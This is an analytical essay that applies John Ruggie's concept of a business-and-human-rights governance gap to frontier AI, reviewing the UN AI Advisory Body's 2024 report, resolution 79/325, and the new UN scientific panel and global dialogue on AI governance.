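# The global governance gap and frontier AI

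## Ruggie's governance gap in business and human rights

A governance gap is a mismatch between the reach of actors or problems and the capacity of institutions to manage the consequences. The political scientist John Ruggie made the term central to the debate on business and human rights with a 2008 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Writers on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, use the term because their subject involves a similar mismatch. A small number of companies build models that people use all over the world, while most of the law that binds those companies is national. The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, for instance, organized its 2024 report around gaps of representation, coordination and implementation.

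Ruggie (2014), in *Global Governance and “New Governance Theory”*, defined governance as the authoritative norms, rules, institutions and practices by which any group, local or global, manages its common affairs. Global governance is governance across borders, where no government has authority over all the participants. A company's home state is the country where it is based, and a host state is a country where it operates or where people use its products. For a Californian AI company, the United States is the home state, and Brazil or Kenya may be a host state.

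### The definition and its forerunners

Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, appointed Ruggie in 2005 as his special representative on business and human rights. The post was unpaid and initially had no budget or staff. It arose from a stalemate over a set of draft "Norms", written by a UN expert body, that would have given companies much the same human rights duties as states. Many human rights groups supported the draft, most of business opposed it, and governments declined to adopt it and asked for further work.

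Three years later, in *Protect, Respect and Remedy*, Ruggie (2008) traced the business and human rights predicament to governance gaps that globalisation had created. These gaps arise where the scope and impact of economic forces and actors exceed "the capacity of societies to manage their adverse consequences". They allow companies of all kinds to do wrong without being adequately punished or repairing the damage.

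Ruggie had described this mismatch before he called it a governance gap. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Business and Human Rights* (2007), he used almost the same words but called it a "fundamental institutional misalignment". In the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Interim report of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General* (2006), he argued from history that markets do not last when they outgrow the capacity of societies to protect their members. Victorian globalisation collapsed, as did the attempt to restore free finance after the First World War, because both made it too hard for governments to meet demands at home for jobs and fairness. The arrangements of 1945 did better because they left room for domestic safety nets. Ruggie's account of the gap was therefore always partly a warning to business that, although corporate abuse harms its victims first, an open world economy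 may not survive the backlash.

### How the gap works

Ruggie begins his account of the mechanism with the legal protections companies had gained. In a bilateral investment treaty, two states promise to protect each other's investors, and more than 2,500 of these treaties were in effect in 2008. Under such a treaty, a foreign investor can take the host state to binding international arbitration and claim damages for the effects of a new law, even if the law raises social or environmental standards and applies equally to domestic firms. Ruggie's example was *Piero Foresti, Laura De Carli and others v. Republic of South Africa*, in which European mining investors challenged South Africa's black economic empowerment laws, which were meant to widen black South Africans' share of the economy. The case was still pending when he cited it, so it shows that investors can bring such claims but not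 how often they win.

Contracts can further limit a government's power to regulate. Some agreements between host governments and investors freeze existing rules for the life of a project, which can be half a century for a mine or pipeline. A study by Ruggie's team and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, found that contracts with countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, constrained regulators significantly more than contracts with OECD members. Differences in country risk did not seem to explain this.

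While the rights of companies grew, the law on their liability changed little. It treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate legal persons. The parent is generally not liable for the subsidiary's wrongs, even if it owns every share, unless it controls the subsidiary so closely that the subsidiary is merely its agent. A company that outsources is further removed from liability, because the law treats a purchase from a supplier as a deal between unrelated parties, even when the supplier is the only source. Someone harmed by a factory or a mine may therefore find that the company with the money and the brand is not legally responsible. If the victim sues in the company's home state anyway, the court may decide that the case belongs in another country's courts.

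Ruggie named two weaknesses in host states. Some governments, particularly in developing countries, lack the institutions to enforce their own laws against transnational firms even when they want to. Others could enforce them but hold back because they compete with their neighbours for investment.

Home states have the capacity that many host states lack, but they also hesitate to regulate their companies' conduct abroad. They fear that the companies will lose business or move their headquarters, and they are unsure how far the law lets them go, though much of their reluctance is political. Experts disagreed about whether international law requires home states to help prevent abuses by their companies overseas, but there was broader agreement that it does not forbid them to, if there is a recognised basis for jurisdiction and the measure is reasonable.

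Competition links these parts of the governance gap. A state that tightens its rules alone, or a firm that raises its standards alone, may lose out to rivals that do neither, so Ruggie concluded that separate actions would be too weak and the response had to be concerted. Only some of the parts are gaps in the ordinary sense of missing or unenforced rules. Weak host states and timid home states fit that description, but investment treaties and the separate legal personality of subsidiaries are existing law working as intended.

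### What the evidence supports

Ruggie called governance gaps the root cause of the problem. His first evidence came from his 2006 report, which surveyed 65 cases of alleged abuse reported by non-governmental organisations. The cases came from 27 countries, which averaged 1.8 on an income scale from one (low) to three (high). Nearly two thirds of the countries were in conflict or had recently come out of it. All but two fell below the world average on a World Bank index of the rule of law, and their mean score on Transparency International's corruption index was 2.6 out of 10. Oil, gas and mining accounted for two thirds of the cases.

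These findings are weaker evidence than they appear. Campaigners pick egregious cases, and Ruggie himself wrote that theirs were unlikely to represent anything but the worst situations. The survey also starts from abuses, so it cannot show how many firms in weakly governed places do no harm, or how often firms in well-governed places do some. And extractive companies go where the minerals are, which is often in poor countries with recent wars, so it is hard to separate the effects of the industry from those of the setting.

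A larger study two years later showed a less clear pattern. For the UN Human Rights Council's *Corporations and human rights* (2008), researchers working for Ruggie's mandate coded 320 allegations that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a public online library, had collected between February 2005 and December 2007. The allegations named more than 250 firms and came from every industry and every region, including Europe and North America. In nearly 60 per cent, the company had allegedly caused the harm by its own acts or omissions; in the rest, it had allegedly contributed to, or benefited from, abuse by someone else. As in the earlier study, nobody tested the merits of the allegations, and the researchers warned against drawing conclusions about which regions or sectors are worst. But the sample does show that complaints of corporate abuse are not confined to badly governed countries.

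Governance gaps can also arise between a state and a purely domestic company, with no foreign subsidiary or investment treaty involved. In the 2007 UN Human Rights Council report, Ruggie wrote that state-owned firms and firms operating in only one country are often worse offenders than the famous multinationals, though he gave no figures. Governments also exempt their own national firms from rules to attract investment and promote exports.

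Another finding of the 320-case study is hard to explain by weak state capacity. About 40 per cent of the cases of indirect involvement affected local communities, and in nine out of ten of those the company had allegedly contributed to or profited from abuse by the state. A government that drives people off their land for a mining project has the capacity to govern but is misusing it.

"Root cause" seems too strong a term for governance gaps, and Ruggie's other phrase, a "permissive environment", seems about right. A governance gap explains why a company faces no obstacle before it does harm and no penalty afterwards, but not why it chose to do harm or why others in the same country did not.

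### The remedy

Ruggie proposed the Protect, Respect and Remedy framework to address the governance gap. It gives states and companies different roles. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by others, including businesses, through policy, regulation and the courts. This duty already existed in international law, but Ruggie criticised governments for interpreting it narrowly. They confined human rights to a weak office, while the trade and investment ministries acted independently of it.

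Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which essentially means doing no harm. This responsibility applies whether or not the local state does its part, and a company cannot offset a breach by doing good elsewhere. To meet it, a company must carry out human rights due diligence, meaning the steps it takes to identify, prevent and address its harmful effects on human rights. Ruggie listed the basic components as adopting a policy, assessing impacts before and during a project, integrating the findings across the company, and tracking results. The scope depends on the company's activities and relationships, however far away the affected people are. One of Ruggie's examples was an internet provider whose privacy violations can endanger users around the world.

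The third pillar is access to remedy for victims through courts, complaint bodies, national human rights institutions and companies' own grievance procedures. Ruggie set minimum standards for the procedures outside the courts, including independence from the parties and a known timetable. He was cautious about proposals for a global ombudsman, which would have to be accessible to everyone despite being far from most of them.

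On 16 June 2011 the Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the UN Guiding Principles, 31 principles with commentary that put the framework into practice. The Council has no power to enforce them. Ruggie's strategy was to get bodies with more direct influence over companies to build the principles into their own standards, and in 2014 he could point to considerable success. The OECD had added to its guidelines for multinational companies a human rights chapter taken almost word for word from the Guiding Principles, and the 42 states that adhere to those guidelines must run complaint mechanisms. The International Finance Corporation had written the core concepts into its lending standards, which many private banks follow.

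Ruggie argued in 2014 that the conditions for a single binding treaty did not exist. Governments had no shared understanding of the problem, home and host states had different interests, and no government would soon subordinate its corporate, investment and trade law to the full range of human rights. He thought legal instruments would be useful later, as precise tools for particular problems. Meanwhile, three systems of governance already shaped what companies do: public law, pressure from civil society, and companies' own internal governance. He saw the practical task as coordinating these systems so that each made up for the weaknesses of the others. He called this polycentric governance, meaning governance from several centres.

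Global Policy Forum, a civil society group that monitors the UN, complained in *Problematic Pragmatism* (2008) that Ruggie had found global governance gaps but offered no global governance solutions. It noted that he had rejected any global legal instrument and passed over a proposed centre that would give developing countries legal support in dealing with transnational companies. Ruggie had already told campaigners in 2007 that he would not confine himself to solutions that might take 25 years to arrive, if they arrived at all.

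The Guiding Principles spread quickly, and due diligence has since moved from voluntary guidance into binding law in several countries and the EU. But Ruggie's 2014 evidence shows that institutions adopted the Principles, not that abuses fell. He had conceded in 2006 that no one had the data to say whether abuses were rising or falling.

### The objection that law made the gap

A more radical criticism challenges the word "gap", which suggests that law is missing. Kampourakis and Lane (2025), in *The Law and Political Economy of Business and Human Rights*, argue that the global economy is full of law, and that this law produces the corporate power that Ruggie treated as a given. They draw on law and political economy, a school of legal thought which holds that legal rules constitute markets as well as regulating them from outside. An old example from this school comes from the American scholar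 Robert Hale. Property law forbids a person without land to take food from someone else's, so that person must work for wages on an employer's terms or go hungry. The state enforces every part of this seemingly private bargain.

Kampourakis and Lane apply the same reasoning to forced labour at the bottom of a supply chain. Ruggie's account starts with a powerful company and a host state too weak to inspect the workshop. Kampourakis and Lane ask how the company became powerful. Contract law permits the lead firm to press its suppliers on price. Limited liability shields its owners, intellectual property and investment treaties protect its position, and trade reforms allowed production to move abroad. They see abuse as the predictable result of these arrangements, which states chose and companies helped to shape. As one example of business resistance to binding rules, they cite the legal scholar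 Penelope Simons on the extractive industry in Canada.

If this is right, due diligence has a serious weakness, because it takes the company's power as given and relies on the company to use it well. Firms write their own plans and risk assessments, which outsiders can hardly check, and the limits of corporate conduct are decided within the firm instead of through public negotiation.

Ruggie died in 2021 and never answered this article, but his earlier work partly addressed its argument. He knew that law had enlarged corporate power. His 2006 report describes how trade agreements and investment treaties increased the rights of transnational firms, and his *Foreword* (2010) to a book on the UN adds that these firms had gained a partial legal personality in international law, once a privilege of states and intergovernmental organisations. He also saw a problem with the company form. Lawmakers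 devised limited liability when the owners of companies were human beings, and it now covers corporate groups with affiliates in up to 200 states and territories.

Ruggie left in place the legal separation between companies in a corporate group. Two dozen law firms surveyed 39 jurisdictions for him and found some form of legal separation and limited liability in every one. He wrote that a global rule making the whole group liable would have been "a purely theoretical exercise". He turned instead to risk management, where companies already act as single units. A multinational adds up its financial and legal risks across the group, regardless of which subsidiary carries them, so it can do the same with risks to human rights.

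This answer concerns what governments would accept. On what causes the gap, Kampourakis and Lane have the better case, because the treaties and the company form that Ruggie listed first in his own account of how it arises are products of law. His definition still holds, because it refers to the capacity of societies, and a government that has signed away part of its power to regulate lacks capacity, as does one that cannot pay its inspectors. But the remedy depends on the cause, since someone has to write a missing rule, while states have to amend or repeal an existing rule that protects harmful conduct. On investment treaties, Ruggie's 2008 report only urged everyone involved to work towards a better balance.

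Kampourakis and Lane acknowledge the limits of their argument. If law enables exploitation so consistently, something must explain why it keeps taking that form, and rewriting statutes may not change that underlying cause. They locate the cause in the social relations of production, meaning who owns, who works and on what terms, and they look to social movements as well as legislators for change. Their analysis goes deeper than Ruggie's, but their remedy is much harder to specify.

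### Weiss and Thakur's five gaps

Ruggie's single gap covers a great deal, so it helps to break it into parts. In *Global Governance and the UN*, for which Ruggie wrote the foreword, Weiss and Thakur (2010) divide the distance between global problems and the available solutions into five gaps. *The UN's Role in Global Governance*, a briefing on the book by the United Nations Intellectual History Project, describes each gap in turn.

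A knowledge gap exists where there is little or no consensus about the nature, causes, gravity or size of a problem, or about the best remedy, as with global warming in the 1990s. A normative gap is the lack of a shared standard of proper behaviour. States may later codify such standards in declarations or treaties. A policy gap is the lack of a linked set of principles and goals with an agreed programme for reaching them. In this framework, policy gaps have a structural cause, because the problems are global but the authority to make policy on them remains with states.

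An institutional gap can exist even when knowledge, norms and policy are in place. There may be no overarching body to deal with the problem. If there is one, it may lack a crucial member, as the World Trade Organization did before China joined, or its resources may not match its task. The compliance gap has three parts: whether states carry out what they agreed, who has the authority and means to monitor them, and whether other states will enforce the rule against a clear offender. Weiss and Thakur regard the compliance gap as the hardest to fill, and often so wide that it looks like a void.

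The UN has generally been better at producing knowledge and norms than at making enforceable decisions, and Ruggie's project fits that record. His surveys narrowed a knowledge gap, though his samples were too weak to close it. The Guiding Principles mainly narrowed the normative gap, since the UN had no agreed standard on business and human rights before them. They depended on national courts and regulators, lenders, and the companies themselves for compliance.

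## The UN advisory body's 2024 report on gaps in AI governance

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened the Advisory Body for 12 months from 26 October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) reports that it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Silicon Republic's *UN AI body* noted that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was a member.

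*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, represents a majority consensus of its members, who served in a personal capacity. Under their terms of reference, they were invited to consider a new international agency for AI but also told to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives".

### The governance deficit

The UN AI Advisory Body identified a "global governance deficit". Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), traced this deficit to the concentration of AI development and most of its rewards among a few private companies in even fewer states. In many jurisdictions, governance could amount to self-regulation by developers. The Advisory Body wrote that this was not enough and that states had to enforce binding norms.

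In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body said that there were plenty of principles but little accountability or remedy for harm, and that compliance was voluntary. National rules stop at the border, so no single country can do much about harm that starts elsewhere. A leading AI company can often do more than most countries acting alone, because it can reduce a model's risks before others build on it. The members described a mismatch between the private sector's dominant role and the "Westphalian" system, in which each state governs its own territory.

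This is very close to Ruggie's definition of a governance gap. But when the Advisory Body divided the deficit into gaps of representation, coordination and implementation, it wrote mostly about states and international organisations.

### Representation: the count of 7 and 118

AI governance has a representation gap when it leaves out people or countries it affects. To measure this gap, the UN AI Advisory Body examined seven initiatives from outside the UN that span more than one region: the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, a group of large economies (both 2019); the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024); a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022); a statement by G7 ministers (2023); and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

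Seven of the UN's 193 member states were party to all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. At the other end, 118 were party to none. That leaves 68 states in between, most of which had joined only one or two. The absences follow a clear regional pattern:

| UN regional group | States party to none of the seven | States in the group |
|---|---|---|
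| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Africa | 48 | 54 |

The figure of seven states is not very informative because the sample determines it. One of the initiatives is a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7's seven members could be party to all of them. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it also depends on what the Advisory Body counted. The sample leaves out regional initiatives, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one of which the Assembly adopted unanimously. A state also does not count as a party just because it belongs to the European Union or the African Union.

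The Advisory Body disclosed these choices. It also noted that the initiatives are not always comparable, that several are open to new supporters, and that participation changes between summits. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul one six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul declaration.

Other publications soon left out these qualifications. ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* reported that 118 countries were missing from any conversation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used the count as evidence that a few countries hold the decision-making power in AI governance. It also stated that only seven countries had taken part in the initiatives, when 75 had taken part in at least one.

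The count measures participation in international texts, not power over the companies that build AI. If all 118 absent states endorsed every text in the sample, they would have more influence over the next declaration but no new authority over a developer in California. The United States, where leading developers are based, is already party to all seven texts, and the Advisory Body still found that compliance was voluntary.

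Representation may also matter for fairness and effectiveness. On fairness, the UN AI Advisory Body argued that people should have a say in rules for a technology that affects them, and pointed out that the main initiatives pay little attention to subjects that matter to some regions, such as access to computing power and discrimination against marginalised groups. On effectiveness, it argued that a country outside the rules can attract developers by offering weaker ones, and that a ban on some kind of AI would be enforceable only if every country accepted it.

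Unlike the argument from fairness, the argument from effectiveness depends on how much AI costs to build, and it is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general. The Advisory Body observed that the most advanced systems, arguably the most important to control, are becoming more expensive to build even as any given level of capability becomes cheaper. As long as only a few countries host developers that can afford to build frontier systems, an agreement among those countries would cover most of the risk from them. Wider agreement becomes necessary as the same capabilities become cheap enough to spread.

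### Coordination: the inventory of UN documents

Coordination gaps arise where initiatives do not fit together, which could leave the world with incompatible sets of rules. Technical standards are one example. By June 2024 the main international standards bodies had published 117 standards related to AI, twice as many as at the end of 2022, but they had not agreed on definitions of basic terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency".

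The UN AI Advisory Body found a similar lack of order inside the UN. Using a February 2024 survey of UN entities, it listed 27 instruments that were not written for AI but may apply to it, and marked 23 of them as binding. They include the main human rights treaties, labour conventions, the Biological Weapons Convention and agreements on trade and copyright. The count of 23 is slightly too low, because the list does not mark the Chemical Weapons Convention or the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement as binding, although both are treaties. The body also listed 29 non-binding documents that deal specifically with AI, such as the World Health Organization's guidance on AI in health care.

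In the Advisory Body's view, the responses in this inventory had developed separately, without an overall strategy. Each UN agency has a specialised mandate and deals with a specialised ministry, so none covers AI as a whole. This is a coordination problem, but there is also a problem that better coordination would not solve. Everything written specifically for AI is voluntary, and someone has to work out how the binding law, which is all general, applies to AI. The treaties also bind states, so they reach companies only through the national laws that states pass to implement them.

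### Implementation: follow-up and money

The implementation gap is the difference between commitments and results. The UN AI Advisory Body called for follow-up, suggested that peer pressure and learning between governments could make them more accountable, and wanted civil society and scientists to hold both governments and companies to account. It did not count broken commitments or examine whether any particular government or company had kept its commitments, so it offers less evidence for this gap than for the other two.

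Most of the report's evidence concerns resources. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country, though the Advisory Body conceded that the measure is imperfect because most of these clusters lack the chips used for advanced AI. It estimated that building AI capacity in the countries that need it would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies, but gave no calculation. The upper figure was less than 1 per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023.

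Existing funds were too small or had other purposes. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which pays for development projects, raised $57.7 million in 2023 for all its work. Its new digital stream had financed a single project worth $250,000, and the private sector had given the fund $83,155 since 2017. The World Bank's Digital Development Partnership was far larger, with $10.7 billion invested by the end of 2022, but it focused on broadband, public digital infrastructure and data.

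The proposed funding would not bring poorer countries close to the frontier. The Advisory Body knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on one three-month training run. The entire annual budget would pay for between five and fourteen such runs. The Advisory Body accepted this limit and aimed only to "put a floor under the AI divide". *Global AI Governance* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that unequal access to computing infrastructure and the data monopolies of platform companies are obstacles to the Advisory Body's principles.

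### The seven recommendations

The UN AI Advisory Body proposed seven measures to fill the gaps. It named the gaps that the panel, the dialogue, the network and the fund would address. The gaps listed in this table for the other three measures are inferred from their tasks.

| Recommendation | Main task | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Report every year on what AI can do, its risks and what remains uncertain | Representation, coordination |
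| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare policies and voluntarily share incidents | Representation, coordination |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and find missing ones | Coordination |
| Capacity development network | Link centres that offer training, computing power and data | Coordination, implementation |
| Global fund | Pay for computing, data and models where countries lack them | Coordination, implementation |
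| Data framework | Agree on principles and model contracts for training data | Coordination, implementation |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | Coordination |

The General Assembly created versions of the panel and the dialogue in 2025.

These proposals are reasonable answers to the three gaps. Every state could join the dialogue, the standards exchange would address the confusion over definitions, and the fund would address the shortage of money. But none of the seven proposals would give anyone authority over developers. Companies could choose whether to take part in the dialogue, contribute to the fund or help draft standards.

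### Why the report stopped short of enforcement

The UN AI Advisory Body had gone further in its interim report. It listed functions that global governance might need, from scientific assessment to enforcement, and estimated how long each would take to set up. It estimated 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment and more than 36 months each for enforcement, emergency response, and monitoring and verification. It also wrote that legally binding norms and enforcement at the global level might prove necessary.

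Paragraph 50 of the final report gives two reasons for the retreat, both from the consultations. Treaty obligations would have to exist before any institution could monitor or enforce them, and nobody had yet made the case for such an institution. Later the UN AI Advisory Body added a political reason, which was that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It decided to concentrate on what the UN could achieve within a year. Some participants in the consultations, however, had asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth".

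The Advisory Body's own examples weaken the point about treaties, although an inspector does need a rule to check against. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty behind it. It issues recommendations and organises peer reviews, and governments and firms that ignore the recommendations damage their reputations. A similar body for AI could begin without a treaty. If a treaty is essential, someone has to start negotiating one, and none of the seven recommendations would do that. Yet the members did urge states to complete a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The lack of political appetite therefore explains their caution better than the legal argument does.

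Guterres had been more ambitious in 2023, when, according to ABC News, he said he would welcome a new UN agency for AI and suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA helps states with peaceful nuclear technology in return for guarantees that they will not use it for weapons. The UN AI Advisory Body doubted that this arrangement would transfer easily to AI. Nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to hide, and governments control much of the material needed to make them, whereas AI is spread across companies as well as states, and its military uses may be neither expensive nor easy to detect.

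The Advisory Body did not rule out an agency. It listed possible tasks for one, including investigating incidents, verifying that states meet their obligations, and coordinating emergency responses and remedies. It also suggested developments that might justify creating one: the prospect of AI systems nobody could control or contain, systems nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy and a member of the body, told reporters that the world did not need an agency for now but might later. Another member, the lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, told Silicon Republic that planning for one should continue.

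The members recognized a tension in this position. They warned that AI moves so fast that a response which waits for a threat to appear may come too late. They proposed monitoring for threats, with the scientific panel studying the question and governments sharing incident reports through the dialogue. But companies often hold the best evidence about their own models, and the proposed mandate gave the panel no right to demand it, so any warning would depend partly on what developers chose to reveal.

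### Ruggie's gap and the critics

The UN AI Advisory Body mentioned the UN Guiding Principles in paragraph 79. It wrote there that accountability and remedy for harm would require engagement with the private sector, and that the UN had experience of such engagement, but it did not develop the idea. It did not recommend that developers carry out human rights due diligence, that home states regulate them, or that victims have a route to compensation. The published selection of UN documents, which is not presented as complete, omits the Guiding Principles.

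Suppose a Californian company's model harms someone in Kenya. Closing the representation gap would include Kenya in more discussions, and closing the coordination gap would make Kenyan and American rules more compatible. Neither would change what American law requires of the company or help the victim sue. The work on implementation comes closer to addressing Ruggie's concern about weak host states, because the capacity network would train officials. The Advisory Body also shared his worry about competition between states, and wanted a global forum partly to prevent regulatory races to the bottom.

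The Advisory Body's focus on states is explained by the UN being an organisation of states, the body's terms of reference concerning international governance, and states being the ones that can regulate companies. But these reasons don't explain why the report doesn't recommend what the states where developers are based should require of them.

Before the final report appeared, the law professor David Kaye reviewed the interim version in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024). He praised the members for starting with the concentration of power, but asked why their solution was interoperability, meaning rules that work together across borders. Such rules would make life more predictable for multinational companies, but a country might be better off with rules designed for its own needs. Kaye was puzzled that the members had not considered competition law, and noted that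 they had mentioned neither the Guiding Principles nor the UN's human rights office. *Responsible AI Governance* (2024), another response to the interim report, suggests a looser arrangement in which states agree on common objectives, and guidelines may overlap with regulation without being identical to it.

The UN AI Advisory Body's final report addresses some of this. It cites the Guiding Principles, gives the human rights office a part in several proposals, and lists competition law as a possible workshop subject, while leaving antitrust policy to national and regional authorities. It reports that small firms in developing countries also complained about the cost of inconsistent standards, so multinationals are not the only ones to gain from interoperability. But Kaye's main question remains, because compatible rules help both large and small developers and do little to reduce the difference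 in power between them.

Global Partners Digital, a human rights and digital policy organisation, objected in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) to the change of direction between the two reports. It had supported the Advisory Body's work and had expected the members to decide which functions global governance needed before planning institutions. Instead, it argued, they had proposed a piecemeal set of additions to an already crowded field and given less weight to common norms based on human rights. It also feared that a central AI office would be less open to outside groups than the existing range of UN forums. The Advisory Body had described the office as small and had proposed to keep using those forums, which partly addresses this concern.

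The disagreement about priorities is harder to settle. Global Partners Digital wanted to prioritise the capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards over wider access to AI. The Advisory Body hoped the global fund could finance its first projects within six months, but set no date for monitoring.

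## The UN's AI panel and dialogue, and whether they can close the gap

### What resolution 79/325 created

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations. Member states had promised both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, limits both to non-military AI.

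The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. UN staff are ineligible, and members must disclose conflicts of interest, but nothing bars people who work for AI companies. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, so the United States and China, which lead the field, can hold at most four seats between them. The Panel must summarise existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It has no right to test a model or to demand information from a company.

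The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can take part. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue says that it is "not a negotiating forum", so that every country can take part on an equal footing. The resolution does not contain that phrase, however, and it requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations between governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. This falls well short of negotiating a treaty, but diplomats will still have to bargain over a text.

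*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) points out that the UN put no new regular-budget money into either body. The Secretariat has to support them from existing resources, and voluntary donations must cover the rest. The UN lists four donors that helped people from developing countries attend the first Dialogue: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry.

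The General Assembly settled on less than the Advisory Body had wanted, with one meeting a year instead of two and no sharing of incident reports. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, set up in January 2025, does some of the work the Advisory Body had planned for an AI office. At the first Dialogue, the Secretary-General announced a network for building AI capacity but was still pressing for the global fund.

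The resolution passed without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, warned that the group's "considerable flexibility" in the talks did not mean it had given up its demand for capacity-building. The United States did not force a vote on the AI resolution, though at the same meeting it forced one on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it.

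### The Panel's preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as its co-chairs. The main warning of its *Preliminary Report*, launched on 1 July 2026, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance* quotes the Panel's view that AI is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt".

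*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. At that rate, task length would grow roughly three- to eightfold between the Panel's annual reports. The Panel has also begun to publish thematic briefs between reports.

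The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument around the world. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the Panel found that governance was largely voluntary and concentrated at the corporate level. This finding is closer to Ruggie's governance gap than the Advisory Body's three categories were, because it concerns who sets the limits on companies. The count does not show whether any of the instruments work, but the Panel plans a separate brief on their effectiveness, which should be more useful.

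The Panel also described a dilemma about timing. Policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may miss the chance to prevent harm. Better science can shorten the wait but cannot remove the dilemma, because someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. That decision depends on whether a false alarm would do more harm than a late response, and people who agree on the facts can disagree about this. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that this would politicise the Panel's work on evidence. They were probably right, since governments that disliked the recommendations would find it easier to dismiss the findings. But this leaves the decision to governments, which receive the report in a forum that has no role in making decisions.

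### The Geneva dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The organisers received 1,532 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building as the top priority, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments evidently worry more about going without AI than about the harm it might do.

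The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
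- Respect for human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the life cycle of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform".

Few delegations would have had reason to object to the first three. None of the four gives a particular duty to a developer or to the state where it is based. On the second day, a panellist had suggested a more specific starting point, the UN Guiding Principles. The co-chairs also acknowledged, in a line quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, which are most of what a negotiation would be about.

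Announcements in Geneva also included a pledge on child safety that the Secretary-General proposed, and an online hub listed more than 350 commitments and initiatives from governments and other groups. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, UN officials presented a survey of the organisation's own work to build AI capacity. It found 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities, of which only 87, or 14 per cent, involved more than one entity. The lack of coordination that the Advisory Body found in UN documents evidently extends to UN projects.

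The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, informed by the Panel's next annual report. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair it. The "common understandings" will then go to a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, where the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. No third Dialogue has a mandate yet.

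### The case for a UN roadmap

Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, wrote that the new structure seeks to close "the current global governance gap", by which they mainly mean that governance efforts are scattered and leave many countries out. They want the first two Dialogues to produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes that governments would negotiate and then carry out.

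The first annex matters most for frontier AI. It would set a common method for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories, thresholds above which developers must disclose information, and minimum standards of transparency. The European Union requires some testing, the United States relies mostly on voluntary arrangements, and many states have no means of testing. With common methods, a regulator in Nairobi could use a test result from London or Washington.

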